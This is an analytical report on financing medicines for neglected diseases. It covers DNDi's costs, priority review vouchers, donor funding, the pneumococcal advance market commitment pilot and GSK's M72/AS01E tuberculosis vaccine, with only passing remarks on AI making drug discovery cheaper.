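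The trial aimed to show that GanLum is no worse than Coartem. *New malaria treatment shows promise against drug-resistant parasites* (ter Kuile, 2025) accordingly describes it as working as well as the standard treatment. GanLum's main advantage will come where artemisinin is failing. It is also easier to take, as one sachet of granules a day for three days, while Coartem takes two doses a day. A third or more of patients on standard treatments don't finish the course.

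The trial left out children who were under two or weighed less than 10 kg, because including them would have slowed recruitment. This is a serious gap, because small children are the most likely to die of malaria. An earlier trial in children aged six months to two years had promising results, and Novartis says it intends to test the drug in babies from two months old.

When the results came out in November 2025, Novartis and MMV planned to apply first to the Swiss regulator. MMV hoped countries would have the drug within 12 to 18 months. Under its agreement with MMV, Novartis will supply GanLum to low- and middle-income countries on a "largely not-for-profit" basis.

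Researchers at the same conference presented a possible competitor, a single-dose combination of four existing malaria drugs. They had given it to 539 people in Gabon. After 28 days, 93 percent were free of parasites, compared with 90 percent of 442 people on standard treatment. A single dose solves the problem of patients not finishing their course of treatment. But malaria parasites in much of Africa already resist two of the four drugs, so the combination may not stay effective as long as one with a new compound.

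### What DNDi's costs leave out

*Keeping the Promise* (2023), which makes the case for PDPs, compares DNDi's cost of €60 million to €190 million per new compound with €1.2 billion in the private sector. Ren cites the better-known industry figure of $2.6 billion. Both industry figures come from DiMasi's estimate, but the lower one is the fairer comparison because it seems to exclude the cost of capital, as DNDi's figures do.

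A closer comparison is with Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate of $379 million for an anti-infective, which includes the cost of capital. To be comparable, DNDi's figures need to include both donated work and the cost of capital. According to DNDi's *Transparency of R&D costs*, companies donate work worth an average of 12.5 percent of the organisation's spending, and five firms provide nearly all of it. The cost of capital then adds about 50 percent to the total, judging by Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate, which is $251 million without it and $379 million with it.

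| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DNDi's published cost, including failures | €60 million | €190 million |
| With donated work | €68 million | €214 million |
| With the cost of capital as well | €102 million | €323 million |
| In dollars at the 2019 exchange rate | $114 million | $361 million |

The middle of this range is about $240 million, so DNDi's drugs still look roughly a third cheaper to develop than the average anti-infective. That gap is much smaller than the factor of ten or more that supporters of PDPs sometimes suggest.

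DNDi also leaves out the earliest research, studies after approval and most of the cost of getting drugs to patients. It estimates the cost of failures from average success rates in a 2003 study of PDPs. Those rates imply that 22 percent of compounds entering Phase 1 win approval, compared with 12.5 percent for all drugs in Sertkaya and colleagues' data. The higher rate may be fair, since anti-infectives tend to succeed more often than other drugs, but DNDi has developed too few new compounds to check it.

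Most of the remaining saving probably comes from the kind of trial DNDi runs. Where existing treatments are dangerous or hard to give, a trial of a few hundred people can show a clear improvement. DNDi also pays its staff less than half what the industry does. But the consultancy Arthur D. Little found that DNDi's costs were broadly similar to those of commercial research contractors for similar work. DNDi's Phase 2 and 3 trials cost €30 million to €45 million per drug, against €34 million to €62 million for the contractors. MSF's large trial of tuberculosis treatments, which cost €33.9 million according to Health Policy Watch's *Why transparency in TB is a matter of life and death*, falls in the same range. A company would not necessarily spend much more than DNDi on the same programme, but it would have no reason to start it.

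### Vouchers for moxidectin and benznidazole

The US priority review voucher is the main way for a neglected disease drug to earn a large sum. By 2019 the FDA had awarded more than 30 vouchers, including those for rare childhood diseases and medical emergencies, and owners had sold them for between $67 million and $350 million each. Even the lowest price would cover DNDi's lowest estimate for developing a new compound.

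Moxidectin is probably the best case for vouchers. It was already a veterinary drug when researchers began testing it against river blindness, a disease caused by parasitic worms that blackflies spread. A WHO programme ran the main trial, in about 1,500 people in Ghana, Liberia and the DRC, but the company involved withdrew before applying for approval. Medicines Development for Global Health, a small Australian non-profit, took over the drug in 2014. It raised $13 million from an investment fund that expected a share of the proceeds from selling the voucher. The FDA approved moxidectin in June 2018, and the non-profit sold the voucher.

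The voucher brought private money to moxidectin, a drug with almost no prospect of sales. That money paid only for the last steps, because other people had found the compound and public funders had already paid for the expensive trial. After approval, the non-profit still had to test the drug in children and gather more safety data before health ministries could give it to whole communities.

The voucher scheme's main weakness is that the law requires neither new research nor an affordable price. Doctors had used benznidazole against Chagas disease for decades when the FDA approved it in 2017, yet its maker, Chemo Group, received a voucher. The company agreed with DNDi to spend a substantial part of the proceeds on diagnosis and treatment in the Americas. In a Colombian pilot that DNDi supported, the number of people screened rose more than tenfold. Patients benefited because DNDi had negotiated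 for them. DNDi and MSF have asked Congress to make new research and an affordable price conditions of receiving a voucher.

Fexinidazole also earned a voucher when the FDA approved it in 2021, and DNDi and Sanofi agreed to share the benefits. But if AI leads to many more drugs for eligible diseases, each voucher will be worth less. Prices peaked at $350 million in 2015 and fell to around $100 million a few years later, as more vouchers came up for sale.

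### The donors behind the drugs

The world spent $4.17 billion on neglected disease research in 2023, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), which reports the annual G-FINDER survey. That was nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak and almost $150 million below the average of the previous decade. Devex's *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* gives $3.7 billion for the same year, also from Impact Global Health. The totals probably differ because they cover different diseases or adjust differently for inflation, but both sources report a large fall since 2018.

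Governments supplied 63 percent of funding for neglected disease R&D in 2023, their lowest share on record. Over about a decade, the US government and the Gates Foundation provided two-thirds of all funding, according to Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*. If the United States provides close to half of the total, a one-third cut in its contribution would remove around $650 million a year, as much as the entire decline in funding since 2018.

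Little of the money that rich countries spend on global health research is available for a trial in Congo. Of the $71 billion they spent from 2007 to 2023, about 90 percent went to institutions at home, according to Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions*. Much of that funds university research, which may help discovery, rather than Phase 3 trials.

The 2023 figures predate the cuts that the Trump administration began in 2025. The administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had supported several PDPs, and cancelled many research grants. The Global Health Technologies Coalition (GHTC), an advocacy group, has collected accounts of research that the cuts interrupted. MMV warned on its website in August 2026, in GHTC's *We cannot afford to lose the fight against drug-resistant malaria* (2026), that funding shortfalls and growing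 drug resistance threaten progress against malaria. The total effect on research spending won't be clear until surveys cover 2025 and later.

Acoziborole would probably have survived the American cuts, because DNDi's list of its main donors includes no US government agency. But Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, which all helped pay for it, have cut their aid budgets too. In June 2026 DNDi and MMV agreed to pool their regulatory expertise. DNDi (2026) calls this the first joint regulatory platform of its kind. *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* (Elçi, 2026) connects such cooperation to the loss of money. Sharing specialists would make sense even without the cuts, though it saves far less than a Phase 3 trial costs.

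Supporters of more funding argue that the returns are enormous. The research group Policy Cures Research estimates that every dollar spent on neglected disease research returns $405 to society. According to Business Quest's summary, the group estimates the gain at 2.83 billion years of healthy life and $49.7 trillion. More than 70 percent of that benefit falls between now and 2040, so the estimate depends partly on products that do not exist yet.

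The estimate also depends on the value placed on a year of healthy life. If the whole $49.7 trillion came from better health, each healthy year would be worth about $17,600, far more than the poorest countries can pay. If each were valued at $500, the return would still be excellent, at about $11 for each dollar spent.

Donors cannot tell from either figure what a particular PDP has added. Novartis had already developed Coartem before it began working with MMV, so it might have developed some later malaria drugs without MMV's help. A fair estimate of MMV's return would have to exclude any drugs that Novartis would have developed anyway. The problem is smaller for acoziborole, because it is hard to imagine any company paying for the trials on its own.

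### Cheaper discovery with a fixed trial budget

Suppose a PDP has €200 million for human trials. Based on the middle of DNDi's published ranges, each compound costs €15 million before human trials and €5 million in Phase 1. Phases 2 and 3 together cost €37.5 million, which we assume splits into €10 million and €27.5 million. With the success rates DNDi uses, the average compound entering Phase 1 costs about €22 million in trials, because many fail before the expensive stages. The budget therefore pays for trials of about nine compounds and yields about two approvals.

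Those nine compounds cost another €139 million to discover and test in animals. The table shows what the PDP could gain if AI halved this cost or helped it choose better compounds.

| Change | Compounds entering Phase 1 | Expected approvals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Early costs halve, trial budget stays fixed | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Early costs halve, savings go to trials | 11.6 | 2.5 |
| Phase 2 pass rate rises from 50 to 65%, trial budget stays fixed | 8.2 | 2.3 |

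If the trial budget stays fixed, cheaper discovery leaves more compounds waiting for trials but produces no extra medicines. The product development partnership gains only if it can move the savings into trials or choose better compounds from the larger pool.

A PDP's donors determine whether it can spend the savings on other work. DNDi could do so with the 47 percent of its income that came without restrictions, but a grant for early research usually has to be spent on early research. When the help is free software, such as MMV's dd4gh, or time donated by a company's chemists, the PDP may have no money to redirect.

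A product development partnership could be choosier about which compounds it tests in people without needing its donors' permission. It could use AI to design several compounds against the same parasite, test them all in animals and send only the best into Phase 1. It could also select for qualities that make a drug more useful, such as a single dose or safety in pregnancy. The number of approvals might hardly change, but each approved drug would help more people. However, AI has not yet been shown to raise Phase 2 success rates, and data on neglected diseases are scarce.

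A PDP short of trial money might do even better by working with existing drugs. DNDi estimates that developing a treatment from them costs €4 million to €32 million, including failures, so €200 million would pay for between six and 50 such treatments. AI could help here too, by suggesting combinations and new uses for drugs whose safety doctors already understand. These treatments will not always be good enough. Patients still needed something simpler than NECT, for example. But treatments based on existing drugs require much less of the money that PDPs find hardest to raise.

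## The purchase guarantee for pneumococcal vaccine

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a form of pull funding, unlike the push funding that product development partnerships rely on. Donors make a binding promise to top up the price of a future product, and a maker that takes the money must accept a price cap. The first AMC, a $1.5 billion pilot, bought vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. When donors pledged the money in 2007, the WHO estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 young children in developing countries each year.

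### A promise to buy a vaccine that does not exist

The economist Michael Kremer proposed the idea in 2000 and developed it with Rachel Glennerster in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*. They had in mind diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect poor countries and had no vaccine. Kremer explains in Chicago Policy Review's *A Better Way to Vaccinate the World* that stronger patents encourage research but make it harder for people to get the results. He wanted AMCs to help with both research and access.

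Donors first set a technical standard and put up a fund. Any company whose vaccine meets the standard can earn a top-up from the fund on the doses it sells. In return, it agrees to keep selling at close to the cost of production after the fund runs out. Without that agreement, a country could start vaccinating children and then find it could not afford to continue.

The country also pays a small part of the price, called a copayment. This protects donors from paying for a vaccine that meets the written standard but is of little use. For example, if genetic engineering wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, no country would order a malaria vaccine and the donors would owe nothing.

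In 2005 a working group at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, turned the proposal into a detailed plan. The group estimated that an advance market commitment (AMC) would need about $3 billion per disease to match what a company could expect to earn from a medicine for rich countries. The figure appears in Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), one of several evaluations commissioned by Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries and ran the pilot.

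### Missing research and missing factories

The working group wanted AMCs for both vaccines that scientists had yet to discover and vaccines that were nearly ready. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain why the two need different designs. An AMC for a distant target, such as a malaria vaccine in 2005, has to pay companies for years of research that may fail. For a close target, companies have already done most of the research, and donors mainly need to get them to build enough factories.

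Pneumococcal vaccine was a close target. The American company Wyeth had sold one in rich countries since 2000. It protected against seven strains, but not several common in Africa and Asia. Wyeth and the British company GSK already had vaccines that covered more strains in late trials. The added strains caused 12 to 25 percent of serious pneumococcal infections in poor countries, according to Snyder, Begor and Berndt in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*.

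Donors can hardly judge whether an early idea for a vaccine will work, but they can learn a good deal from published trials once a vaccine is close to the market. Copayments therefore matter less for a close target. By that stage, however, the company knows much more than donors do about what each dose costs to make, which makes it hard to set a fair price.

Donors chose pneumococcus because it killed so many children and because they wanted quick results. Political incentives also favour vaccines that are nearly finished. A company with such a vaccine has a strong reason to lobby for an advance market commitment (AMC), and a politician may not want to put effort into a vaccine that will arrive after the next election or two.

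### Why companies build too little

A company has to build a vaccine factory before it knows what price it will get. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes this as a hold-up problem.

Suppose a factory costs $2 per dose to build, and each dose then costs another $2 to make. A dose that a donor values at $5 is worth producing, since the total cost is $4. But once the company has built the factory, it cannot recover that money by not selling, so it is better off accepting any price above $2. The company and the donor therefore bargain over the $3 difference between the donor's value and the cost of making the dose. If they split it evenly, the company recovers only $1.50 of the $2 it spent on the factory. A company that expects this will not build capacity for that dose.

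It will build only for doses worth at least $6 to the donor, because half of the $4 gain then covers the factory. In general, the company stops adding capacity where

P(Q) = c + κ/β

P(Q) is the donor's value for the last dose when yearly capacity is Q, c is the cost of making a dose, κ is the factory cost per dose, and β is the company's share of the gain from bargaining. If the donor and the company were a single organisation, it would add capacity until P(Q) = c + κ.

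To illustrate the shortfall, suppose the donor values the first dose at $10, and the value of an additional dose falls by 3 cents for every million doses added to yearly supply. The single organisation would build capacity for 200 million doses a year. A company that gets half the gain would build capacity for 133 million, and one that gets a quarter would build none. Vaccine makers have reason to expect a small share, because Gavi buys for dozens of countries and the public presses companies to keep prices low.

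### Why a plain subsidy fails

The obvious remedy, a subsidy on each dose until the fund runs out, does little to speed up production if there is only one supplier. At $3.50 a dose, $1.5 billion covers about 429 million doses. A company that makes 200 million doses a year would collect all the money in a little over two years, and one that makes 55 million would collect it all in almost eight. The slower company loses nothing by waiting if the unspent money earns interest for it.

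In the model, the company's profit with a plain subsidy is

π(Q) + βF

where π(Q) is its profit without an AMC and F is the size of the fund. The added term, βF, does not depend on capacity, so the best capacity is still 133 million doses. The donors have given away F without getting an extra dose. A plain subsidy could still persuade a company to begin research, because it raises the total profit from having a vaccine at all.

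Donors can fix this by capping each company's share of the fund in proportion to the capacity it commits to. A company that commits to half the target supply can then earn at most half the money. The added term becomes βF × Q/T, where T is the target supply, so each increase in capacity earns the company more. In the example, a subsidy that averages $2 a dose over the life of the factory would raise capacity to the full 200 million.

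Snyder and two colleagues simulated the pneumococcal market with and without this link between supply and subsidy. Except where the table shows different values, they assumed one maker, factory costs of $4 per dose of yearly capacity, and demand for 200 million doses a year.

| Situation | Yearly supply with the link | Yearly supply without it |
|---|---|---|
| One maker | 200 million | 55 million |
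| Two makers | 200 million | 187 million |
| Three makers | 200 million | 200 million |
| Donors unsure what a dose costs to make | 164 million | 85 million |
| Even chance that nobody wants the vaccine | 0 | 37 million |
| Factory costs of $10 per dose | 0 | 32 million |

Competition can serve the same purpose as the link, because a company that builds slowly will lose the money to its rivals. The pilot's designers worried that only one or two companies would take part, so the link was a sensible precaution. But the link also makes small plants less attractive. In the last two rows, the company builds nothing with the link, but without it would build a small plant and draw on the fund slowly.

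### The pilot's terms

Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged the money. Gavi launched the AMC in 2009 with a target of 200 million doses a year for 73 countries. A company that agreed to supply a share of that target each year for ten years secured the same share of the fund. In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer, which had bought Wyeth, each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target, and so each secured $225 million.

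The companies could charge at most $3.50 a dose, and the fund added another $3.50 on the first doses, for a total of $7. At that rate, $225 million subsidises about 64 million doses. That is 21 percent of the 300 million doses in the contract, or a little over two years' supply. Averaged over all ten years, the subsidy comes to 75 cents a dose.

The $1.5 billion was only a small part of the total cost. Two billion doses at $3.50 each would cost another $7 billion. Snyder and colleagues estimated that Gavi would have to pay $6.3 billion of that. Copayments, which began at 20 cents a dose in the poorest countries, would cover the rest.

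Gavi was also free to buy less than the companies had promised to supply. UNICEF, which handles Gavi's purchases, guaranteed to buy only 20 percent of the first year's supply, 15 percent of the second year's and 10 percent of the third year's. In the simulation, guarantees of this size were enough to restore supply to 200 million doses despite uncertain demand. But GSK and Pfizer told Dalberg that the guarantees, worth about 6 percent of the contracts, were too small to affect their decisions. The companies' account is probably more reliable, since the simulation used round numbers and a very simple model of demand.

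### Where the fund went

The final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), gives each company's subsidy. The last column of the table is calculated using the X/200 rule.

| Recipient | Subsidy | Share of fund | Implied yearly pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $698 million | 47% | 93 million doses |
| GSK | $540 million | 36% | 72 million doses |
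| Serum Institute of India | $75 million | 5% | 10 million doses |
| Not allocated | $187 million | 12% | – |

Pfizer received the most because more countries chose its vaccine. The donors moved the unallocated money to Gavi's other pneumococcal work and to COVAX, its programme for COVID vaccines.

The Serum Institute, a large Indian manufacturer, charged $2 a dose. Under the pilot's rules, the fund added $5 to each subsidised dose to bring the total to $7, so the company received its full $75 million subsidy after 15 million doses. Charging a lower price meant it received the same subsidy sooner. GSK and Pfizer would also have gained no extra subsidy by charging less, and Gavi partly blames this design for the weak price competition.

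### More vaccine, after some shortages

Supply grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million a year from 2016. GSK says it invested $400 million in production, and Pfizer says it invested more than $100 million. Both had planned some expansion before the AMC began, so the AMC accounts for only part of the growth.

Almost every country that wanted to introduce the vaccine in 2012 or 2013 had to wait, partly because there was too little of it. GSK's production problems removed 14 million doses from the 2013 supply, and Bangladesh and Nigeria were delayed by more than a year. Gavi had also held back part of the fund for a third maker. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) concludes that GSK and Pfizer expanded more slowly as a result.

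Later the companies sometimes had too much vaccine because Gavi and UNICEF regularly overestimated how much countries would order and how soon. Both companies told the evaluators that they had paid to store unsold doses and had stopped relying on the forecasts. This distrust weakens an AMC, which works only if companies believe that the buyers will appear. In 2020, when COVID disrupted vaccination, the AMC bought 139 million doses, 14 percent fewer than in 2019, according to Precision Vaccinations (2021).

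By 2018 nearly half of the children in Gavi countries were getting all their doses of pneumococcal vaccine, a higher share than in the rest of the world. By the end of 2020, 60 of the 73 Gavi countries had introduced the vaccine. Gavi had required that at least 70 percent of a country's infants already receive a basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The rule shut out Chad, North Korea and South Sudan, and kept the pneumococcal vaccine from children in some of the countries least able to treat pneumonia. Gavi dropped the rule for routine vaccination in 2020.

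India, the largest gap, did not start until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer and colleagues calculate that full Indian participation would have enlarged the programme by 53 percent. Even if donors could have bought a year of healthy life elsewhere for $150, a 9 percent chance of bringing India in would have justified dropping the copayment of 20 cents a dose for every country. But there is little evidence that the copayment caused India's delay.

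### How many lives the AMC saved

Kremer and his co-authors estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives among more than 150 million immunised children. Boston Consulting Group estimates that it saved 230,000 to 290,000 lives up to 2015. Both figures count all the lives the vaccine saved, but countries would have bought some of the vaccine without an AMC, so neither figure measures how many lives the AMC itself saved.

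Kremer and colleagues compared pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which prevents severe diarrhoea and which Gavi bought in roughly the same years without an advance market commitment. For each year after a vaccine's launch, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide. Pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine. If it had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised. At three doses per infant and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, that would have meant a loss of about 12.7 million healthy years.

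The comparison is useful but probably overstates the AMC's effect. Snyder and colleagues point out that a change in funding priorities and early doubts about safety in developing countries slowed the rollout of rotavirus vaccine. Pneumococcal vaccine also had advantages unrelated to the AMC, including a strong WHO recommendation and a campaign to make governments aware of the disease. Gavi had decided to offer it in 2006, before the donors pledged their money. By March 2015 Gavi had spent $1.18 billion of its other funds on the vaccine, in addition to $851 million from the AMC. With that much funding, the vaccine might have spread quickly under any purchasing scheme.

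The final evaluation also compared pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccines against HPV and against Hib, another cause of meningitis. Both reached Gavi countries more slowly than pneumococcal vaccine did. This makes it less likely that rotavirus vaccine was an unrepresentative comparison, but it does not separate the effect of the AMC from that of the other help pneumococcal vaccine received.

The AMC could have been worthwhile even if it caused only a small part of the difference. By 2019 Gavi had committed about $1.24 billion of the fund. Adding the price of the doses for 67 million infants brings the cost to $1.9 billion, or about $150 per healthy year if the AMC caused the whole difference. If it caused a tenth, the cost was about $1,000 per healthy year. That meets the WHO's old standard for very good value, which was one year's average income per person ($1,638 in Gavi countries in 2009).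 But it would be a poor result if other programmes could have bought a healthy year for $500.

Pneumonia of all kinds still kills 610,000 children under five, according to Secure PCV's *What's new in pneumococcal disease control?* (2026).

### Did donors overpay?

MSF and other critics say the AMC overpaid two wealthy companies for vaccines they had already developed. MSF campaigned for a price of $5 per child, less than half the $10.50 that three doses cost at the start.

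The cost of GSK's factory supports the critics. The plant, in Singapore, cost $411 million and could make 300 million doses a year, which works out to about $1.40 per dose of yearly capacity. At that rate, capacity for a 30-million-dose contract costs roughly $41 million, yet the contract came with a $225 million subsidy. GSK also seems to have begun planning the plant before discussions of the AMC started.

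Kremer and colleagues reply that donors had to meet the companies' reservation price, the lowest price at which the companies would take part. This price can be well above the cost of production, for example because a company fears that a low price for Gavi will lead richer countries to demand one too. In early talks, the companies proposed $10 to $20 a dose, though that may have been a bargaining position.

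The authors also argue that offering too little would have been a much worse mistake than offering too much. They compare the $3.50 price with a price of $2, which would have saved donors $1.50 a dose to spend on other health programmes. But if the companies had refused the lower price, children would have lost a year of healthy life for every 16 doses they did not get. The table gives the highest risk of refusal at which the $2 offer would still have been the better choice.

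| Cost of a healthy year through other programmes | Highest acceptable risk of refusal |
|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

This is a good argument for being generous, but it can justify almost any price. When other programmes cost $1,638 per healthy year, under the same formula $7 is a better price than $3.50 if the lower price carries just a 4 percent risk of refusal. The argument also treats a refusal as final, although donors could have started low and raised their offer after a delay. All three authors sat on the expert group that helped design the pilot, so they are not neutral.

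The strength of their defence therefore depends on how likely a refusal was. Dalberg simulated the decision using what the designers knew at the time and found that a company with high production costs had about a 60 percent chance of taking part at $3.50. The designers wanted both companies to take part, to protect against shortages, and they set a single price cap for both. So the cap had to be high enough for whichever company had the higher costs, which left the other with a larger profit.

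In hindsight, the price seems generous. Dalberg estimated that companies needed a yearly return of 10 to 20 percent to take part, and in most of its scenarios they earned at least that. A low-cost company could have reached that range without a subsidy by selling 750 million doses at $3.50, while a high-cost company would have needed at least $4 a dose and a fairly cheap factory. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both companies stayed in when the price fell to $2.90.

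On this evidence, $3.50 was a reasonable offer in 2009, but the fund probably paid at least one company more than necessary. The critics have a stronger case against the later contracts, because the terms of the subsidy stayed the same even after Gavi had seen what the companies could do.

A rough calculation for one 30-million-dose contract at the opening price shows how the benefit was divided. It assumes that a dose costs $2 to make, which is the Serum Institute's price, although GSK's and Pfizer's costs may well be higher.

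| Party | Healthy year worth $500 | Healthy year worth $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Children (health) | $9.45 billion | $1.89 billion |
| Donors and governments | –$1.28 billion | –$1.28 billion |
| Maker, before factory and research costs | $0.68 billion | $0.68 billion |
| Total | $8.85 billion | $1.29 billion |

The maker captures 8 percent of the benefit if a year of healthy life is worth $500 and 52 percent if it is worth $100. The $100 value is close to the threshold that Snyder and colleagues used in 2011 for a highly cost-effective health programme. At that value, the benefit to children is still worth more than donors and governments pay, but only about 50 percent more.

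### Prices and the third maker

By 2020 Pfizer's price had fallen to $2.90 a dose and GSK's to $3.05, much less than other buyers paid. In 2019 the US government paid $137, and poorer countries in the Americas that bought outside Gavi paid $12 or more. But the price in Gavi countries fell by less than a fifth in ten years, which disappointed those who had expected the AMC to create real competition.

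They had been counting on the Serum Institute, whose vaccine arrived in 2020, five years late. The vaccine was hard to make, and regulatory problems in India helped stretch the trials to eight or nine years. The Gates Foundation had also given the company a grant in return for a promise of low prices, so both push and pull funding contributed.

The Serum Institute's $2 price was about 30 percent below Pfizer's. By August 2021, Uzbekistan had adopted its vaccine, and Kenya and Kyrgyzstan had asked to switch to it. Kremer and colleagues think that reserving part of the fund may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter. If so, the reserve helped poor countries eventually get a cheaper vaccine, though it had also contributed to the early shortages.

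Another possible competitor, the Korean company SK Chemicals, gave up its vaccine after losing a patent case against Pfizer. Money set aside for new makers does not help a company if an existing maker can use a patent to keep it out of the market.

### What the pilot says about research

The pilot is weak evidence on whether an AMC can draw research towards neglected diseases. European regulators approved GSK's vaccine in 2009, the year the AMC began, and Pfizer's a year later. None of the five makers interviewed for the final evaluation said the AMC had noticeably sped up its research. The evaluators found no sign that it had, and Boston Consulting Group reached much the same conclusion in 2015.

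The AMC led GSK and Pfizer to develop four-dose vials, which are cheaper and take up less refrigerator space in a clinic. To do this, they had to add a preservative, retest the vaccine and get new approvals. One of the companies said it would not have paid for this work without the AMC. So the promise of a market affected research, but only on how to deliver vaccines the companies already had.

An AMC for a distant target would need more money per company and different rules. In the earlier example, a product had to earn $900 million after the cost of making each dose to be worth developing. Suppose donors offer $1.5 billion, paid soon after approval, for a vaccine that nobody has discovered. A company that expects the whole fund will start work. If the donors reserve half for later makers, as competition might seem to require, the first company can count on only $750 million and will not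 start.

Cheaper discovery could change that decision. If AI cut discovery costs fiftyfold, the required revenue in the example would fall to $704 million, and half the fund would be enough. The inputs are invented, and a company would want more if it thought a rival might finish first. But the example shows how cheap discovery and a purchase guarantee could work together against a disease when neither would be enough alone.

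### AMCs since the pilot

COVID led to several promises to buy vaccines that were still in trials. In 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine. This deal came closer to Kremer and Glennerster's original idea than the pneumococcal pilot did, because Pfizer bore the risk that its research would fail. But it was an easy case, since a rich government was buying for its own people and other rich countries wanted the vaccine too.

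Gavi also called part of COVAX an AMC and set out to raise $2 billion for it. Gavi made a separate deal with each manufacturer, whereas the pneumococcal AMC had offered every company the same terms.

Kremer and colleagues also list proposals for tuberculosis drugs, low-carbon technology and farming. The best-known AMC for a distant target is Frontier, which Stripe, Alphabet and several other companies started in 2022. It promised to spend $925 million on removing carbon dioxide from the air, mostly with methods that hardly anyone had yet used on a large scale. Frontier pays some young suppliers in advance because they could not otherwise afford to build anything.

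A small vaccine developer would have the same difficulty paying for its trials. Large companies can usually afford trials but may not want to fund them, as happened with the tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E.

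## A tuberculosis vaccine that waited for its final trial

M72/AS01E is a vaccine meant to stop people who carry the tuberculosis (TB) bacterium from falling ill. It has been in development since the early 2000s. In 2018, a trial in Africa suggested that it prevents about half of cases, but the larger trial that regulators need before they can approve it did not begin until March 2024. Cheaper discovery would not have shortened this wait, because the vaccine had been discovered long before.

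TB killed 1.23 million people in 2024, more than any other infection, according to Gates MRI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Gates MRI, the Gates Medical Research Institute, is the non-profit now developing the new vaccine. The only existing TB vaccine, BCG, is about a century old. It protects small children against some severe forms of the disease but does little to prevent TB of the lungs in adults, the form that spreads most. About a quarter of the world's people carry the bacterium, but in most of them it stays dormant, often for life.

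### A protein and an adjuvant

The vaccine has two parts. M72 is a single protein made from two proteins of the TB bacterium, which the immune system learns to recognise. AS01E is an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. *Research and development of new tuberculosis vaccines* lists the adjuvant's components as MPL, a fatty molecule, and QS21, a plant extract, held in tiny bubbles of fat. QS21 comes from the bark of a Chilean tree.

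Public money helped develop both parts of the vaccine, as ProPublica reported in 2023 in *How big pharma company stalled tuberculosis vaccine to pursue bigger profits*. The microbiologist Steven Reed took his idea for the vaccine to GSK in 1994, and his team spent more than $2 million of US federal money on trials over the next decade. The adjuvant came out of work on a malaria vaccine with the US Army, whose scientists tested combinations of ingredients on monkeys and human volunteers. GSK patented the adjuvant, then paid $300 million for the company that owned the rights to MPL and secured most of the supply of the bark extract.

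GSK also uses the adjuvant in Shingrix, its vaccine against shingles, a painful rash that mostly affects older people. Shingrix brought in more than $14 billion between 2018 and 2023.

### Promising results from few cases

*Phase 2b placebo-controlled trial of M72/AS01E candidate vaccine to prevent active tuberculosis* (Van Der Meeren, Hatherill and colleagues, 2018) reported the first evidence that the vaccine protects people. The trial enrolled 3,575 adults in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia. All had a positive blood test for TB infection but no sign of illness, and none had HIV. Half received two doses of the vaccine a month apart, and half received a placebo. A final analysis followed in 2019.

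| | First analysis (2018) | Final analysis (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Average follow-up | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| TB cases in the vaccine group | 10 | 13 |
| TB cases in the placebo group | 22 | 26 |
| Efficacy | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 2.9 to 78.2% | 2.1 to 74.2% |

There were so few cases that the vaccine could plausibly prevent anywhere from almost none to three-quarters of TB. The estimate also depended on what counted as a case. In the first analysis, efficacy was 70 percent for cases confirmed by at least two laboratory tests, but only 29 percent when the count included everyone doctors decided to treat for TB. An effective vaccine would produce this pattern if some of the people treated did not have TB, but chance could also produce it.

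Efficacy was 84 percent in people aged 25 or under and 10 percent in older people. These figures are based on 15 and 17 cases, so they are a poor guide to whom health services should vaccinate. The vaccine caused more sore arms and flu-like symptoms than the placebo, but serious side effects were about equally rare with both.

### Why GSK did not pay for Phase 3

Researchers learned the first results in April 2018 and expected GSK to start Phase 3 quickly, but GSK announced no plans. In 2019 the WHO held meetings about the vaccine's future. Thomas Breuer, then chief medical officer of GSK's vaccine division, said the company would hand the vaccine to an organisation that agreed to cover further development, manufacturing and legal liability. GSK would keep the sales rights in richer countries and control of the adjuvant. It had only enough adjuvant for its other vaccines, so the new developer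 would also have to pay an estimated $200 million to expand production.

Julio Croda, who represented Brazil's government at the meeting, told ProPublica that he had authority to spend substantial public money on a trial. He wanted GSK to share its technology and intellectual property in return, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

GSK licensed the vaccine to Gates MRI in January 2020. Gates MRI leads development and sponsors the trials, while GSK provides the adjuvant, according to the Gates Foundation's *Bill and Melinda Gates Medical Research Institute license for continued development* (2020). GSK says it received no upfront fee or royalties, only a small incentive to invest in its global health work. ProPublica found a $10 million licensing payment in Gates MRI's tax records for 2020.

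Funding for Phase 3 took longer to secure. In June 2023 the Gates Foundation and Wellcome pledged $550 million. That was about six times the average cost of a Phase 3 trial and more than four times what the world was spending on TB vaccine research each year.

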